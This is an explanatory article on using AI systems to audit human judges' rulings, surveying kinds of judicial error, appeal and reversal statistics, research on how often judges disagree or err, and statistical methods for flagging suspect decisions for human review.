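# AI auditing of judges: finding errors in court rulings and the risks of machine oversight

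## Judicial error, appeal and the idea of a machine auditor

An AI auditor of judges is a computer system that examines human judges' rulings and flags those that may be wrong. A flag is a request for a person to review the ruling and has no effect by itself. Courts in several countries already use AI. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares its use in Brazil, China and the United States for core judicial work, court management and dealings with the public. In such uses, the ordinary safeguard is a judge who checks the machine's output. An AI auditor instead checks the judge's rulings, and a second person decides whether each flag is justified.

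### What counts as an error

A judge can go wrong in several ways, and some are much easier to detect than others.

A legal error is a ruling that misstates or misapplies the governing law. For example, a judge might dismiss a tenant's claim because the tenant did not give notice in writing, when the statute requires notice but does not require it to be written. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models find mistakes in Chinese criminal judgments, includes legal errors such as convictions for the wrong one of two similar offenses and judgments that punish the main offense but overlook a second.

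When a judge makes an error of fact, the mistake is about what happened rather than about the law. For example, a judge believes an eyewitness and finds that the defendant was at the scene, but years later a DNA test points to someone else. This kind of mistake is hard for any auditor that sees only documents to catch, because the written ruling may look flawless.

A sentence or award can fall outside the range the law allows or outside the range judges usually give. If a statute caps a fine at five times the sum involved, and the judge miscalculates the sum and fines the defendant seven times the true amount, the fine is unlawful. If a statute allows up to ten years and a judge imposes eight where colleagues usually impose three, the judge has broken no rule, and whether the sentence is an error is debatable.

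Clerical and citation errors are the most obvious kind of judicial error. In 2025 two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out misnamed parties, nonexistent declarations and invented quotations, according to National Law Review's *AI for Judges Is Both Inevitable and a Good Thing, Done Correctly* (2025). The article attributed the errors to generative AI, but the courts gave no explanation at the time. A machine can check for such errors without any theory of what makes a ruling correct, for example by searching the cited case for a quotation.

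Identifying harder errors requires some theory of what counts as an error. In *Machines Finding Injustice*, an early proposal for a machine auditor, Laqueur and Copus (2020) count a decision as an error if most judges would consider it one. They accept that an outsider might have good arguments that all the judges are wrong, but reply that appeal courts enforce the consensus view anyway. The definition is workable, but an auditor built on it cannot detect a mistake that most judges share.

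### How courts correct errors now

The main remedy for judicial error is appeal. In the US federal courts, a single district judge makes the first decision and a panel of three circuit judges hears the appeal. In rare cases, a larger group of the circuit's judges rehears the case ("en banc") or the Supreme Court reviews it. Laqueur and Copus give four reasons to expect the later decision to be better. Panel members have to argue with one another; having several votes reduces the effect of one judge's mistakes; higher courts can devote more time and staff to each case; and if the screening of appeals works, a disproportionate share of the cases that reach higher courts were wrongly decided.

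Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of judges is right more often than a single judge if each judge is right more than half the time and they vote independently. Three judges who are each right 70 percent of the time will reach the correct majority decision about 78 percent of the time. Judges with the same training may well make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

An appeal is not a second trial. How freely the higher court may substitute its own view depends on the standard of review, meaning the degree of deference it owes to the lower court on that kind of question. Georgetown Law Writing Center's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) sets out the American scheme, of which three parts matter most:

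- On questions of law, such as the meaning of a statute, the higher court decides "de novo", that is, afresh and with no deference.
- A trial judge's findings of fact stand unless they are "clearly erroneous". The Supreme Court has explained this as a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". Where the evidence permits two views, the trial judge's choice survives even if the appeal judges would have chosen the other.
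- Discretionary rulings, where the judge had to weigh many factors, stand unless the judge abused that discretion. Reversal is rare here unless the judge ignored a relevant factor, relied on an irrelevant one or got the law wrong.

Appeal judges defer to the trial judge mainly because the trial judge saw and heard the witnesses and they did not. The line between law and fact is blurry, because whether agreed facts satisfy a legal test is partly a question of each. Federal courts choose the standard of review by whether the question is mainly legal or mainly factual, whereas the general guide in Michigan Courts' *Standard of Review* places the application of law to facts under abuse of discretion.

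A ruling affirmed on appeal is not necessarily correct, because a higher court may uphold a finding that its own judges would not have made. A machine auditor trained on the results of appeals therefore learns which rulings higher courts overturn, but many wrong rulings are not overturned.

Even a proven error may not change the outcome of a case. Kansas Judicial Council's *Standards and Scope of Appellate Review* (2018) describes three steps in reviewing an appeal: whether the court can consider the complaint at all, whether an error occurred under the applicable standard, and whether the error requires reversal. An error that does not require reversal is called "harmless". For example, if a judge wrongly admitted one piece of hearsay, but a video and three witnesses proved the same fact, the verdict will normally stand even if an auditor correctly identifies the error.

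A judgment becomes final once the deadline for appeal has passed or the last court has ruled. It then binds the parties even if it was wrong, with narrow exceptions. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, cites Justice Robert Jackson's 1953 remark that the Supreme Court's justices are "infallible only because we are final". Finality lets people spend damages or sell a disputed house without fear that the case will start again.

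Most rulings are never appealed. In the US immigration courts, Hasday reports, about one-fifth of judges' cases go to the Board of Immigration Appeals, and about a quarter of the Board's decisions go on to a federal court. Parties filed 41,824 appeals in the federal courts of appeals in the year to September 30, 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B*, which excludes the specialized Federal Circuit. In the same year those courts decided 24,318 appeals on the merits. U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* puts the share reversed at 7.9 percent, counting partial reversals as affirmances. This rate is a poor measure of how often trial judges err, because the losing side chooses what to appeal. Nearly every litigant who appeals gets no further than a three-judge panel. U.S. Courts' *Table B-10* records 42 en banc decisions among the 24,318, and the Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023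 and 2024 Terms, according to Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026).

Copus (2020), in *Statistical Precedent*, calculates that the circuit courts reviewed 1.5 percent of their decisions en banc in 1964 but only 0.19 percent by the time the paper was written. Their caseload grew more than fourteenfold between 1960 and 2010. The Ninth Circuit alone receives around 800 petitions a year for en banc review, and one of its judges told Congress that picking out the deserving ones is labor-intensive.

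Courts screen appeals in two main ways, and Laqueur and Copus find both inadequate. The first is to use fees, paperwork and delay to deter people with weak cases from appealing, but fees high enough to do this well would also shut out poor litigants with good cases. The second is a quick preliminary review, often by staff attorneys, which costs money and misses things because it is quick.

Screening can also be uneven. Bell, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *The Recon Approach*, studied parole in California, where the state board holds about 6,000 hearings a year. The governor's office reviews every decision to grant parole but only a small fraction of the denials, so a mistaken release is far more likely to be reviewed than a mistaken refusal. The case for a machine auditor rests largely on gaps like this one, because a program could go through all the denials and pick out a manageable number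 for people to read.

### The reversed direction of oversight

Most machine learning in criminal law predicts what defendants or prisoners will do. Bell and colleagues, a team of legal scholars and computer scientists, propose using it to study the officials who decide the cases. One part of their software, called reconnaissance, would turn some 30,000 parole hearing transcripts into a table with about fifty facts per hearing and show which facts tend to sway the outcome. The other part, reconsideration, would look for cases that break the pattern. If commissioners grant parole in 90 percent of hearings that share a certain combination of features, the tool would flag the 10 percent that ended in denial.

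Baseball already uses a machine to check a human official. In a system that Hasday describes from the top minor league, the human umpire calls every pitch, and each team may challenge a few calls, which an automated tracking system then reviews. A team that wins its challenge keeps it, so teams have reason to save their challenges for clear mistakes. Auditing judges differs in two large ways. An auditor's flag would not be final, as the automated call is. Courts also have no equivalent of the radar that measures where the ball went, though even baseball officials have had trouble agreeing on what the strike zone should be.

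An AI auditor is easy to confuse with three other kinds of court AI: AI judges, drafting assistants and risk scores. An AI judge decides the case, though it may use the same methods as an auditor, because one way to audit a ruling is to predict the result and compare it with the judge's decision. If the system disagrees with a human judge, an AI judge's answer prevails, while an auditor refers the case to a person. A drafting assistant writes or summarizes text that the judge then adopts or changes. Li and colleagues distinguish their own task, review, from both prediction and drafting because it starts from a finished judgment and looks for errors in it. A risk score estimates a defendant's future conduct, such as the chance of reoffending, and the judge receives it before deciding.

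Laqueur and Copus argue that the standard objections to risk scores, which are that they hide their reasoning, build in racial bias and deny people an individual explanation, largely don't apply to an auditor. A human still makes both the original decision and the review decision, and gives reasons for each. That seems right but incomplete. If reviewers spend their time on flagged cases, they have less for the others, and someone whose case was wrongly decided but not flagged may be worse off than before. Reviewers might also come to follow the flags every time. Hasday calls bail algorithms "in essence, robot judges" even though judges can override them, and the description would fit an auditor whose flags were always followed.

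### When an audit can happen

The earliest point at which a program could audit a ruling is the draft, before the judge issues it. Errors are easiest to correct then, because a false quotation can be removed before it affects anyone outside the judge's chambers. Circuit judges used to do a version of this check by circulating draft opinions to the whole court, though Copus notes that some of the larger courts have given up the practice. But a program that comments on drafts also influences the decision, and starts to resemble the drafting assistant.

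An audit can also take place after judgment but before the time for appeal or internal review runs out. In California, a parole denial does not become final until 120 days after the hearing. Bell and colleagues would use that time to process the transcript and get a flagged case reopened. They mention sending flags to the parole board's own review unit, the governor's office and lawyers who bring appeals. The choice of recipient matters because the board would use a flag for internal quality control, while a prisoner's lawyer could use it to challenge the denial.

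The last possibility is to audit closed cases. The obstacle is that judgments are treated as final, though legal systems differ in how strictly they apply this principle. In China, as Li and colleagues explain, prosecutors may examine finalized judgments and seek a retrial if the court misapplied the law, so they could act on an old case that an audit flags. Where no such route exists, an audit can still show a court where its mistakes cluster, but it will seldom help the person who lost.

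### What an auditor measures a ruling against

Four terms are used to describe how well an auditor performs. Sensitivity is the share of wrong rulings that it flags, and specificity is the share of correct rulings that it leaves alone. The base rate is the share of all audited rulings that contain an error, and precision is the share of flags that point to a real error. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the auditor, so when errors are rare, most of the flags from even a good auditor can be false alarms. Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which rulings are wrong, so every auditor needs a standard for identifying errors, and researchers have used or proposed three.

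A machine auditor could compare a ruling with the court's own past decisions. Copus's "statistical precedent" is a model's estimate of how often a court has reversed similar cases, based on features such as the subject matter, the lower court's ruling, the lower judge's identity and the text of the briefs. An estimate near 0 or 100 percent marks an easy case. If the estimate is 95 percent and the panel affirms anyway, Copus would have the court flag the decision and send it to judges outside the panel, who could comment or consider en banc review. An estimate near 50 percent means that the law is unsettled, and the court may do better to set a precedent that settles it.

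Laqueur and Copus defend this standard with a thought experiment in which every judge votes many times on every case, on good days and bad, and the majority rules. No court could do this, but a model of past decisions can approximate it because the effect of which judge happened to hear each case averages out. A prejudice that runs through the whole court would remain. Bell and colleagues consider what would happen if commissioners were less likely to parole Black candidates. A denial for a Black candidate would fit the pattern, so the tool would be less likely to flag it, and feedback from later reversals would deepen the skew. They propose publishing the patterns alongside the flags so that someone can notice the prejudice and correct for it, though this depends on someone with power over the system wanting to do so.

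Researchers can also judge a ruling by what happened later. In bail cases the law's aim is fairly clear, and they can see whether a released defendant missed court or was arrested again. Hasday sets out the objections. A defendant who misses a hearing because of a sick child has not fled, and arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol. Later conduct is also visible only for the people whom judges released (the problem of selective labels), so nobody learns whether those in jail would have behaved well. And in most fields of law no later event of this kind can show whether the judge was right, for example about whether a workplace was hostile or a contract was broken. Hasday suggests using reversal by a higher court, which exists in nearly every field. This measure has a similar limit, since it covers only the rulings that someone appealed.

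The remaining method is to check rulings against the text of the law. Li and colleagues assembled 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, inserted errors into some by hand, and asked language models to detect, classify and correct them. This approach needs no history of similar cases, and it could in principle expose a mistake that a whole court makes routinely. It works best where the statute gives numbers, such as maximum terms and fines, and helps much less where the statute uses words like "reasonable". It also takes the facts from the case file, so if the judge believed the wrong witness, the auditor relies on the same mistaken facts.

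The standards for identifying errors can contradict one another. If a court has ignored a statutory minimum fine for years and one judge begins to apply it, an auditor that uses past patterns will flag that judge, while an auditor that uses the statute will flag all the others.

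## How often judges err and disagree

No court keeps a list of its own wrong rulings, so researchers estimate how many there are. Estimates range from about 1 percent of rulings to 20 percent or more, largely because studies count different things. Some count convictions that later evidence overturned, or false statements in published opinions. The largest body of work measures the disagreement rate, which is the share of cases that two judges would decide differently on the same record. Disagreement is easier to observe than error because researchers don't have to determine the right answer. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman 2014) formally shows how the disagreement rate can also set a minimum for the error rate.

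### The same file before many judges

The most direct test of disagreement is to give many judges the same case. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes such a test, which the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont ran on themselves in 1974. Fifty judges each received up to thirty presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare on convicted defendants. The reports arrived five a week, and the judges wrote down the sentence they would impose for each. Twenty of the reports came from real cases, with names and dates changed, and the organizers chose them to resemble the circuit's usual cases. Judges returned 1,442 of the 1,465 reports.

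The spread was very wide. These are five of the twenty cases:

| Offense | Harshest sentence | Median sentence | Most lenient sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years in prison, $65,000 fine | 10 years in prison, $50,000 fine | 3 years in prison |
| Bank robbery | 18 years in prison, $5,000 fine | 10 years in prison | 5 years in prison |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years in prison | 3 years in prison | 4 years' probation |
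| Illegal entry | 3 years in prison | 3 months in prison, then unsupervised probation | Suspended sentence if the defendant left the country |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years in prison | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. In 12 cases, that disagreement remained even after excluding the five harshest and five most lenient sentences. Parole would have narrowed some of the gaps in time served. In the extortion case, for example, the sentences would have allowed parole after anywhere from one year to six years and eight months. But parole would not have resolved disagreements over whether to impose prison or probation.

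Partridge and Eldridge also found that a few habitually harsh or lenient judges explained little of the disagreement. Almost every judge was harsher than colleagues in some cases and more lenient in others, and no pattern accounted for the switches. Long experience on the bench did not make judges agree more, and differences between districts were small compared with differences between judges in the same district. An auditor that compared only judges' average sentences would therefore miss most of this disagreement.

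The judges knew that nobody would go to prison, and a few returned unlawful sentences, which suggests that they took less care than they would in court. This may have exaggerated their disagreement. On the other hand, every judge read the same report, whereas in real cases different probation officers would have described similar defendants differently and added to the spread. Partridge and Eldridge looked separately at experienced judges sentencing for familiar offenses, where carelessness should matter less, and found about the same range. They concluded that the experiment reasonably approximated the circuit's courtrooms. They also warned that the twenty cases were not a statistical sample, so 16 in 20 does not mean that judges would split over prison in 80 percent of all cases.

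The rankings excluded unlawful sentences, so the extortion defendant could lawfully have received either 3 years or 20. The study is strong evidence that judges disagree but shows almost nothing about how often they make legal errors.

### Random assignment

Experiments of this kind take up a lot of judges' time, so most later researchers have instead compared judges within courthouses that assign cases at random. Every judge in such a courthouse should receive roughly the same mix of strong and weak cases, so large differences in outcomes must come mainly from the judges.

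Immigration judges in the United States differ widely in how often they grant asylum. An applicant must show a "well-founded fear of persecution" on grounds such as religion or political opinion, and a single judge decides. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analyzed 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 percent. Half of the Miami judges granted asylum to Colombians at rates more than 50 percent above or below the court's average.

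Asylum officers, who hear many claims before they reach a court, varied just as much. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues examined 133,000 decisions by 884 officers. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68 percent. In the immigration courts, an applicant's chances also varied with the quality of legal representation and the judge's gender and earlier career. These court findings are correlations, so they cannot show, for example, that a former government lawyer denies more claims because of that experience.

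The gaps between judges have persisted. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research project that compiles government records, covers each judge's decisions over the six years to August 2025. Individual judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 percent in San Francisco and from 2.6 to 92.4 percent in New York City. These figures are a less direct comparison of judges than the Miami figures because they mix nationalities and years. A judge who hears mostly detained applicants, or who joined the court after grant rates had fallen, will have a lower rate for reasons unrelated to temperament.

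Even the choice of which cases to count can distort the comparison. Many studies leave out claims that applicants abandoned or withdrew. Fischman found that applicants in New York were more likely to give up their claims when their judge seldom granted asylum. Leaving out these cases removes some of the strict judges' unsuccessful applicants from the data, so those judges look more generous than they are.

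Judges' sentences also continued to differ after Congress tried to make them more uniform. Fischman notes that studies of sentencing disparity did much to motivate the federal sentencing guidelines, which narrowed judges' choices from 1987. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations*, based on hundreds of thousands of court and Justice Department records, still found large differences between judges, for instance in the typical drug sentences given by judges in the Northern District of Texas.

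### The same judge at different hours

Studies of random assignment compare one judge with another, but a judge may also decide similar cases differently from one day or hour to the next. The best-known evidence is a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. It covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges, and two food breaks divided each judge's working day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65 percent to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65 percent after a break. Many readers concluded that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

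Critics soon pointed out that the cases were not heard in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that scheduling could still explain much of it. Favorable rulings take longer, so if a judge puts off long cases when a break is near, the cases heard at the end of the session will mostly be quick refusals.

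The study shows that the time of a hearing before these boards predicted its result, but it is weak evidence that hunger was the cause. An auditor that flagged denials because they came just before lunch might be flagging the weakest applications rather than errors.

### From disagreement to a minimum error rate

Suppose two judges receive random samples of the same pool of asylum cases, and one grants 20 percent while the other grants 60 percent. They never decide the same case, so nobody can directly observe how often they disagree. But their grant rates imply that they would reach different decisions in roughly 40 to 80 percent of the cases if both decided the whole pool.

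Suppose both judges decide the same 100 cases. They disagree least, on 40 cases, if the strict judge's 20 grants are all among the lenient judge's 60. They disagree most, on 80 cases, if their grants do not overlap. In general, if the judges grant shares *a* and *b* of the cases, the disagreement rate *D* is at least the difference between *a* and *b*, and at most the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*.

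Now assume that every case has exactly one right answer. Whenever the judges disagree, one of them must be wrong. At least 40 disagreements therefore mean at least 40 wrong decisions among the 200 that the two judges make, an average error rate of at least 20 percent. In the cases where they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong, and any shared mistakes come on top:

average error rate = *D*/2 + the share of cases in which both judges are wrong

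The calculation does not show which judge is at fault. If the law calls for asylum in 20 of the 100 cases, the strict judge could be right every time and the lenient judge wrong in 40. If it calls for asylum in 60, the reverse could be true. If the right number is 40, each could be wrong in 20. The minimum average error rate is 20 percent in all three situations. The calculation also does not identify any individual wrong ruling, so an auditor needs another method for choosing what to flag.

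In a conference draft of the article, Fischman applied the same reasoning to a whole court, using 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants in the New York immigration court in 2003. Restricting the data to one nationality, one year and one court made it more likely that the judges had comparable cases. Among judges with at least 50 of these cases, grant rates ranged from 2 to 89 percent and were spread fairly evenly, so the variation was not due to a few outliers. Two judges picked at random would have disagreed on 29 to 52 percent of cases. If each case had one right answer, at least 20 percent of the decisions were wrong.

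"Wrong" here covers both factual and legal errors. Judges might disagree about what counts as a well-founded fear or whether the applicant was telling the truth, and the grant rates don't show which kind of disagreement is involved.

### Cases without a single right answer

Legal philosophers disagree about the important assumption that each case has one right answer. Ronald Dworkin held that the law always supplies an answer, even if judges fail to find it. H. L. A. Hart thought that it does in most cases but occasionally does not. More skeptical writers have treated law as little more than a prediction of what courts will do, which leaves little room to call a court's decision a legal mistake.

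Fischman's method works without settling this dispute. If the law permits either result in some share *u* of cases, the judges can disagree in those cases without either being wrong. For two judges, the minimum average error rate becomes (*D* − *u*)/2, or zero if *u* is larger than *D*. With the grant rates of 20 and 60 percent, the smallest possible disagreement is 40 percent. If the law permits either result in 20 percent of cases, the minimum error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent. If it permits either result in 40 percent, it is possible that neither judge ever makes a mistake.

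In the New York data, the minimum error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent if a fifth of the cases had no single right answer. It reaches zero only if at least 84 percent of the cases had no single right answer. The 84 percent figure depends only on the strictest and most lenient judges, since a zero error rate requires that neither was ever wrong. One unusual judge can therefore change it a lot.

Fischman reports that Stephen Legomsky, an immigration scholar, thinks many asylum cases are open, and a phrase like "well-founded fear" does leave room for reasonable judges to differ. But a good part of an asylum hearing concerns what happened to the applicant, and that question has a true answer even if the judge cannot reliably discover it. It seems hard to believe that more than four-fifths of the New York cases were open in the sense required. Some of the judges were very probably making many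 mistakes, though we cannot tell from the data which ones.

The answer affects what an auditor should do with a disputed case. If the law permits both results, there is no error, and a flag would be useful only as a sign that the court should settle the question for future cases.

### Why agreement does not prove correctness

Two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree on every case or on none. A reform that brings judges' grant rates closer together may therefore leave them disagreeing just as often about individual cases.

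US Supreme Court justices decide the same cases, so their votes illustrate how far averages can mislead. According to Fischman, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time in the 2000 to 2009 Terms, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62 percent. From these averages alone, their disagreement rate could have been anywhere from 33 to 91 percent. The actual rate was 41 percent, fairly close to the minimum. The minimum is a less reliable estimate when judges can't be ranked consistently from strict to lenient, as was the case for sentencing judges in the Second Circuit.

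Even if judges agreed on every case, their decisions could still be wrong. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges decide every case wrongly in the same way. If a third judge joins and decides every case correctly, the court's error rate falls even though its judges disagree more.

American immigration courts have recently become much more uniform. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94.1 percent of asylum cases in June 2026 and granted asylum in 5.5 percent. When grants are this rare, judges have little room to disagree. If all the judges had drawn their cases from one national pool, two picked at random would have disagreed on at most about 10 percent of cases, compared with at least 29 percent in New York in 2003.

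This increase in agreement does not show whether the rulings were accurate. The government had replaced much of the bench. In fiscal 2025 and 2026, 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned, about 38 percent of the number employed at the end of fiscal 2024. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg Law report that senior officials told new judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances and advised them to deny claims without holding hearings. Such pressure would make judges agree whether or not the denials were correct.

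TRAC also found that, of the 130 judges who stayed on the bench and decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters had a higher denial rate at the end than at the beginning, and that the increase averaged 33 percentage points. Government policy and the mix of cases also changed over these years, and grant rates had been falling since before the change of administration, so the increase does not prove that the recent denials are wrong. But an auditor trained only on decisions from mid-2026 would treat grants of asylum as abnormal and would tend to flag them.

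Some legal theorists would reply that an answer is legally correct because judges share it. Laqueur and Copus rely on a similar idea when they define an error as a decision most judges would consider wrong. Fischman adds the condition that the judges must be representative of the wider legal community, which is hard to assume when the government has just selected or removed many of them.

### Wrong convictions

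Criminal cases sometimes allow a more direct check, because new evidence can show that a convicted person was innocent. Death penalty cases are the best source of such evidence, since lawyers and courts examine them more closely than almost any others. A 2014 study by Samuel Gross and colleagues covered defendants sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 through 2004. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's summary, only 1.6 percent had been exonerated by the time of the study, but Gross and colleagues estimated that 4.1 percent were wrongly convicted and called that figure conservative.

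The difference comes from people who leave death row without being cleared. Many have their sentences reduced to imprisonment, and far fewer lawyers then keep investigating their cases. Gross and colleagues estimated how many exonerations there would have been if everyone had kept receiving the scrutiny given to people facing execution. The actual count therefore understates the problem by more than half, even in the most closely examined part of the system. The undercount is probably much worse for lesser crimes, although the 4.1 percent rate cannot be applied to them.

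Most of these mistakes would be hard to find by auditing judges' rulings, because usually a jury convicted and the problem lay in the evidence. A judge can rule correctly on every legal question in a trial where the main witness is lying. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* reports that, in a registry of American exonerations, perjury or false accusation played a part in 64.7 percent of cases and official misconduct in 61.6 percent, followed by misleading forensic evidence, inadequate defense lawyers, mistaken identification and false confessions. Most cases involved several factors. Ordinary appeals have the same weakness. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* explains that they generally deal with procedural errors and rarely lead to exoneration.

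Exonerations reveal mistakes only in convictions, and only where someone finds new evidence. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, tried to estimate the accuracy of both convictions and acquittals without knowing the truth in any particular case. The data came from 290 criminal trials in 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona, where each judge said what verdict he or she would have given without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 77 percent of cases. An older study of more than 3,500 trials in the 1950s had found 80 percent. Judges and juries both convict most defendants, so even by chance they would have agreed in about 62 percent of cases.

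Spencer's simplest estimate assumes that judge and jury are each right with the same probability *p* and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Setting this equal to the 77 percent agreement rate gives a *p* of about 87 percent. This fits the earlier argument about disagreement. Each is wrong in half of the 23 percent of cases where they disagree, or 11.5 percent of all cases, and both are wrong in a little under 2 percent, so each has an error rate of about 13 percent.

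The equation has another solution, with *p* at 13 percent, because judges and juries would agree just as often if both were usually wrong. Spencer sensibly takes the higher solution, but 87 percent is probably still too high for juries. Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar may fool both, and these shared mistakes raise the estimated accuracy.

A more elaborate model, which also used ratings of how strong the evidence was, gave estimates for the judges themselves: 87 to 88 percent accuracy, compared with 83 to 85 percent for juries, a difference well within the margin of error. Judges seemed more likely than juries to convict the innocent and less likely to acquit the guilty. They would have convicted about 98 percent of truly guilty defendants, compared with about 87 percent for juries, but would have acquitted only about 62 percent of those who were truly not guilty,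 compared with 75 to 80 percent for juries.

These figures need a lot of caution. Los Angeles and Washington were in the study because their juries often failed to reach a verdict, and Spencer warns against applying the results even to other trials in the same four places. The judges' verdicts had no consequences. No one investigated whether the defendants were guilty; "truly guilty" is a category the model infers from patterns of agreement. The estimate of 62 percent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The study is mainly useful for showing that an error rate of one in eight is compatible with a level of agreement that many people would find reassuring.

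### False statements in Supreme Court opinions

Another approach is to check what judges write against outside sources. In 2017 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, examined a random sample of 83 US Supreme Court majority opinions issued from 2011 through 2015. The reporters checked only "legislative facts", which are claims about how the world works rather than about the parties to the case. They found such claims in 24 of the opinions and errors in seven of those 24.

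Some of the errors were easy to check. In *United States v. Windsor*, a 2013 case on same-sex marriage, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that only a handful of states prohibit first cousins from marrying, but half of them did. Other errors took investigation. In a 2011 case about background checks on NASA contractors, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that 88 percent of private companies carry out such checks, a figure from a brief by a trade association of background screeners. When ProPublica asked for the source, the association gave several explanations that proved untrue and eventually admitted that it could not find one.

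Seven opinions are 29 percent of 24 but 8 percent of 83. ProPublica considered the sample far too small to calculate an error rate for the Court. A false statement also does not mean that the Court reached the wrong result. The decision in *Windsor* did not depend on marriages between cousins, and the justices might have ruled for NASA without the invented statistic.

Mistakes of this kind can survive for a long time because no higher court can correct them. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the detention of certain immigrants without bail and said that detention during an appeal usually lasted about four months. The government told the Court in 2016 that the true average was nearly 13 months. The original figure was still in the opinion on the Court's website when ProPublica published its review. An auditor that compared a ruling's factual claims with their sources could find some of these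 errors soon after publication, though it would have struggled with the NASA statistic, which had a citation but no supporting evidence.

### Why reversal rates mislead

Court systems often measure quality by how many rulings higher courts overturn. This is easy, since the courts already have the data, and it can produce very flattering results. According to the Kazakh news site El.kz, the head of Kazakhstan's Supreme Court told the president in a report on the courts' work in 2024 that 98.9 percent of local courts' rulings had been recognized as lawful and reasonable. El.kz does not explain how the figure was calculated. If it is the share of rulings that no higher court set aside, it shows very little about how many were correct.

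Suppose a court issues 1,000 rulings, 100 of them wrong. The losing side appeals 30 of the wrong rulings, and the higher court corrects 11. The court could then report that 98.9 percent of its rulings were lawful, although only 90 percent were. It could improve this figure by deciding cases better, but also by making appeals more expensive or having its appeal judges reverse less often.

The American figure, a reversal rate of 7.9 percent in the federal courts of appeals, is a share of appeals decided on the merits, not of all rulings. This makes it look much worse than Kazakhstan's, but the two are not comparable. The American rate is also a poor estimate of errors among all rulings. Losing parties have most reason to appeal when they think the judge was wrong and the stakes are high, so errors could be more common among appealed rulings than among the rest. But parties who are poor or have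 no lawyer may leave even an obvious mistake unchallenged.

Parties affect the data before any appeal by choosing which cases to settle. Fischman describes a model by George Priest and Benjamin Klein in which parties settle cases with a predictable result and go to court over the close ones. If so, the cases that judges decide are harder than the average dispute, and a high rate of disagreement or reversal may reflect that difficulty rather than the quality of the judges.

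Deference makes the reversal rate even harder to interpret. Two trial judges who err equally often can have different reversal rates if one mostly makes factual findings and the other mostly interprets statutes. A reversal also does not always mean the trial judge made a mistake at the time, because the law may have changed while the appeal was pending.

The reversal rate also depends on how much time appeal judges have. *Lightened Scrutiny*, a 2011 article by Bert Huang that Copus cites, examines the federal appeals courts for the Second and Ninth Circuits. As immigration appeals took up more of these courts' work, the courts reversed a smaller share of rulings in civil cases. Copus's explanation is that the appeal judges had less attention for civil cases and let more errors through, which is more plausible than trial judges happening to become more accurate in civil cases at the same time.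 An auditor trained on reversals from those years would learn to miss some of the same errors.

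## Statistical methods for finding suspect rulings

A reversal rate combines thousands of different appeals into one number, so it cannot identify individual suspect rulings. To find those, a statistical model estimates what usually happens in cases with certain features and measures how far each ruling departs from that. Researchers have built such models from evidence of how the rest of the court decides similar cases and, for bail, how defendants behaved after their release.

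### Estimating what other panels would do

Because a different panel of judges might have decided the same appeal the other way, Copus defines the "degree of error" of a trial court's ruling as the percentage of all possible appeal panels that would reverse it after careful review. The appeal panel's own decision also has a degree of error. If 20 percent of panels would reverse the ruling, a decision to affirm it has a degree of error of 20 percent, and a decision to reverse it has one of 80 percent.

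The estimate has to come from past cases, and it is hard to decide which ones count as similar. Copus imagines a judge who searches the court's records for civil cases in which the plaintiff had no lawyer and finds that the court reversed 16 percent of them. That group is very broad, so the judge adds details such as a corporate defendant, a particular trial judge and a published opinion. Only six cases now match, and the court reversed four of them. When the judge drops the publication condition, 231 cases match, and the court reversed 21. The estimated chance of reversal for the same appeal is therefore 16, 67 or 9 percent, depending on which past cases the judge compares it with.

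A broad search for similar past cases includes some that are not really alike, but narrowing it leaves too few for a reliable comparison. The shortage grows quickly as the search matches more details. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 possible types of case, so a court with 10,000 past decisions would have an average of only about ten of each type.

Machine learning deals with this by building many candidate models on one part of the data, checking their predictions on another part, and keeping the model that predicts best. It can also give a feature partial weight, whereas the judge's search had to either include it or ignore it. In Copus's case, the best method was gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting mistakes left by the earlier ones.

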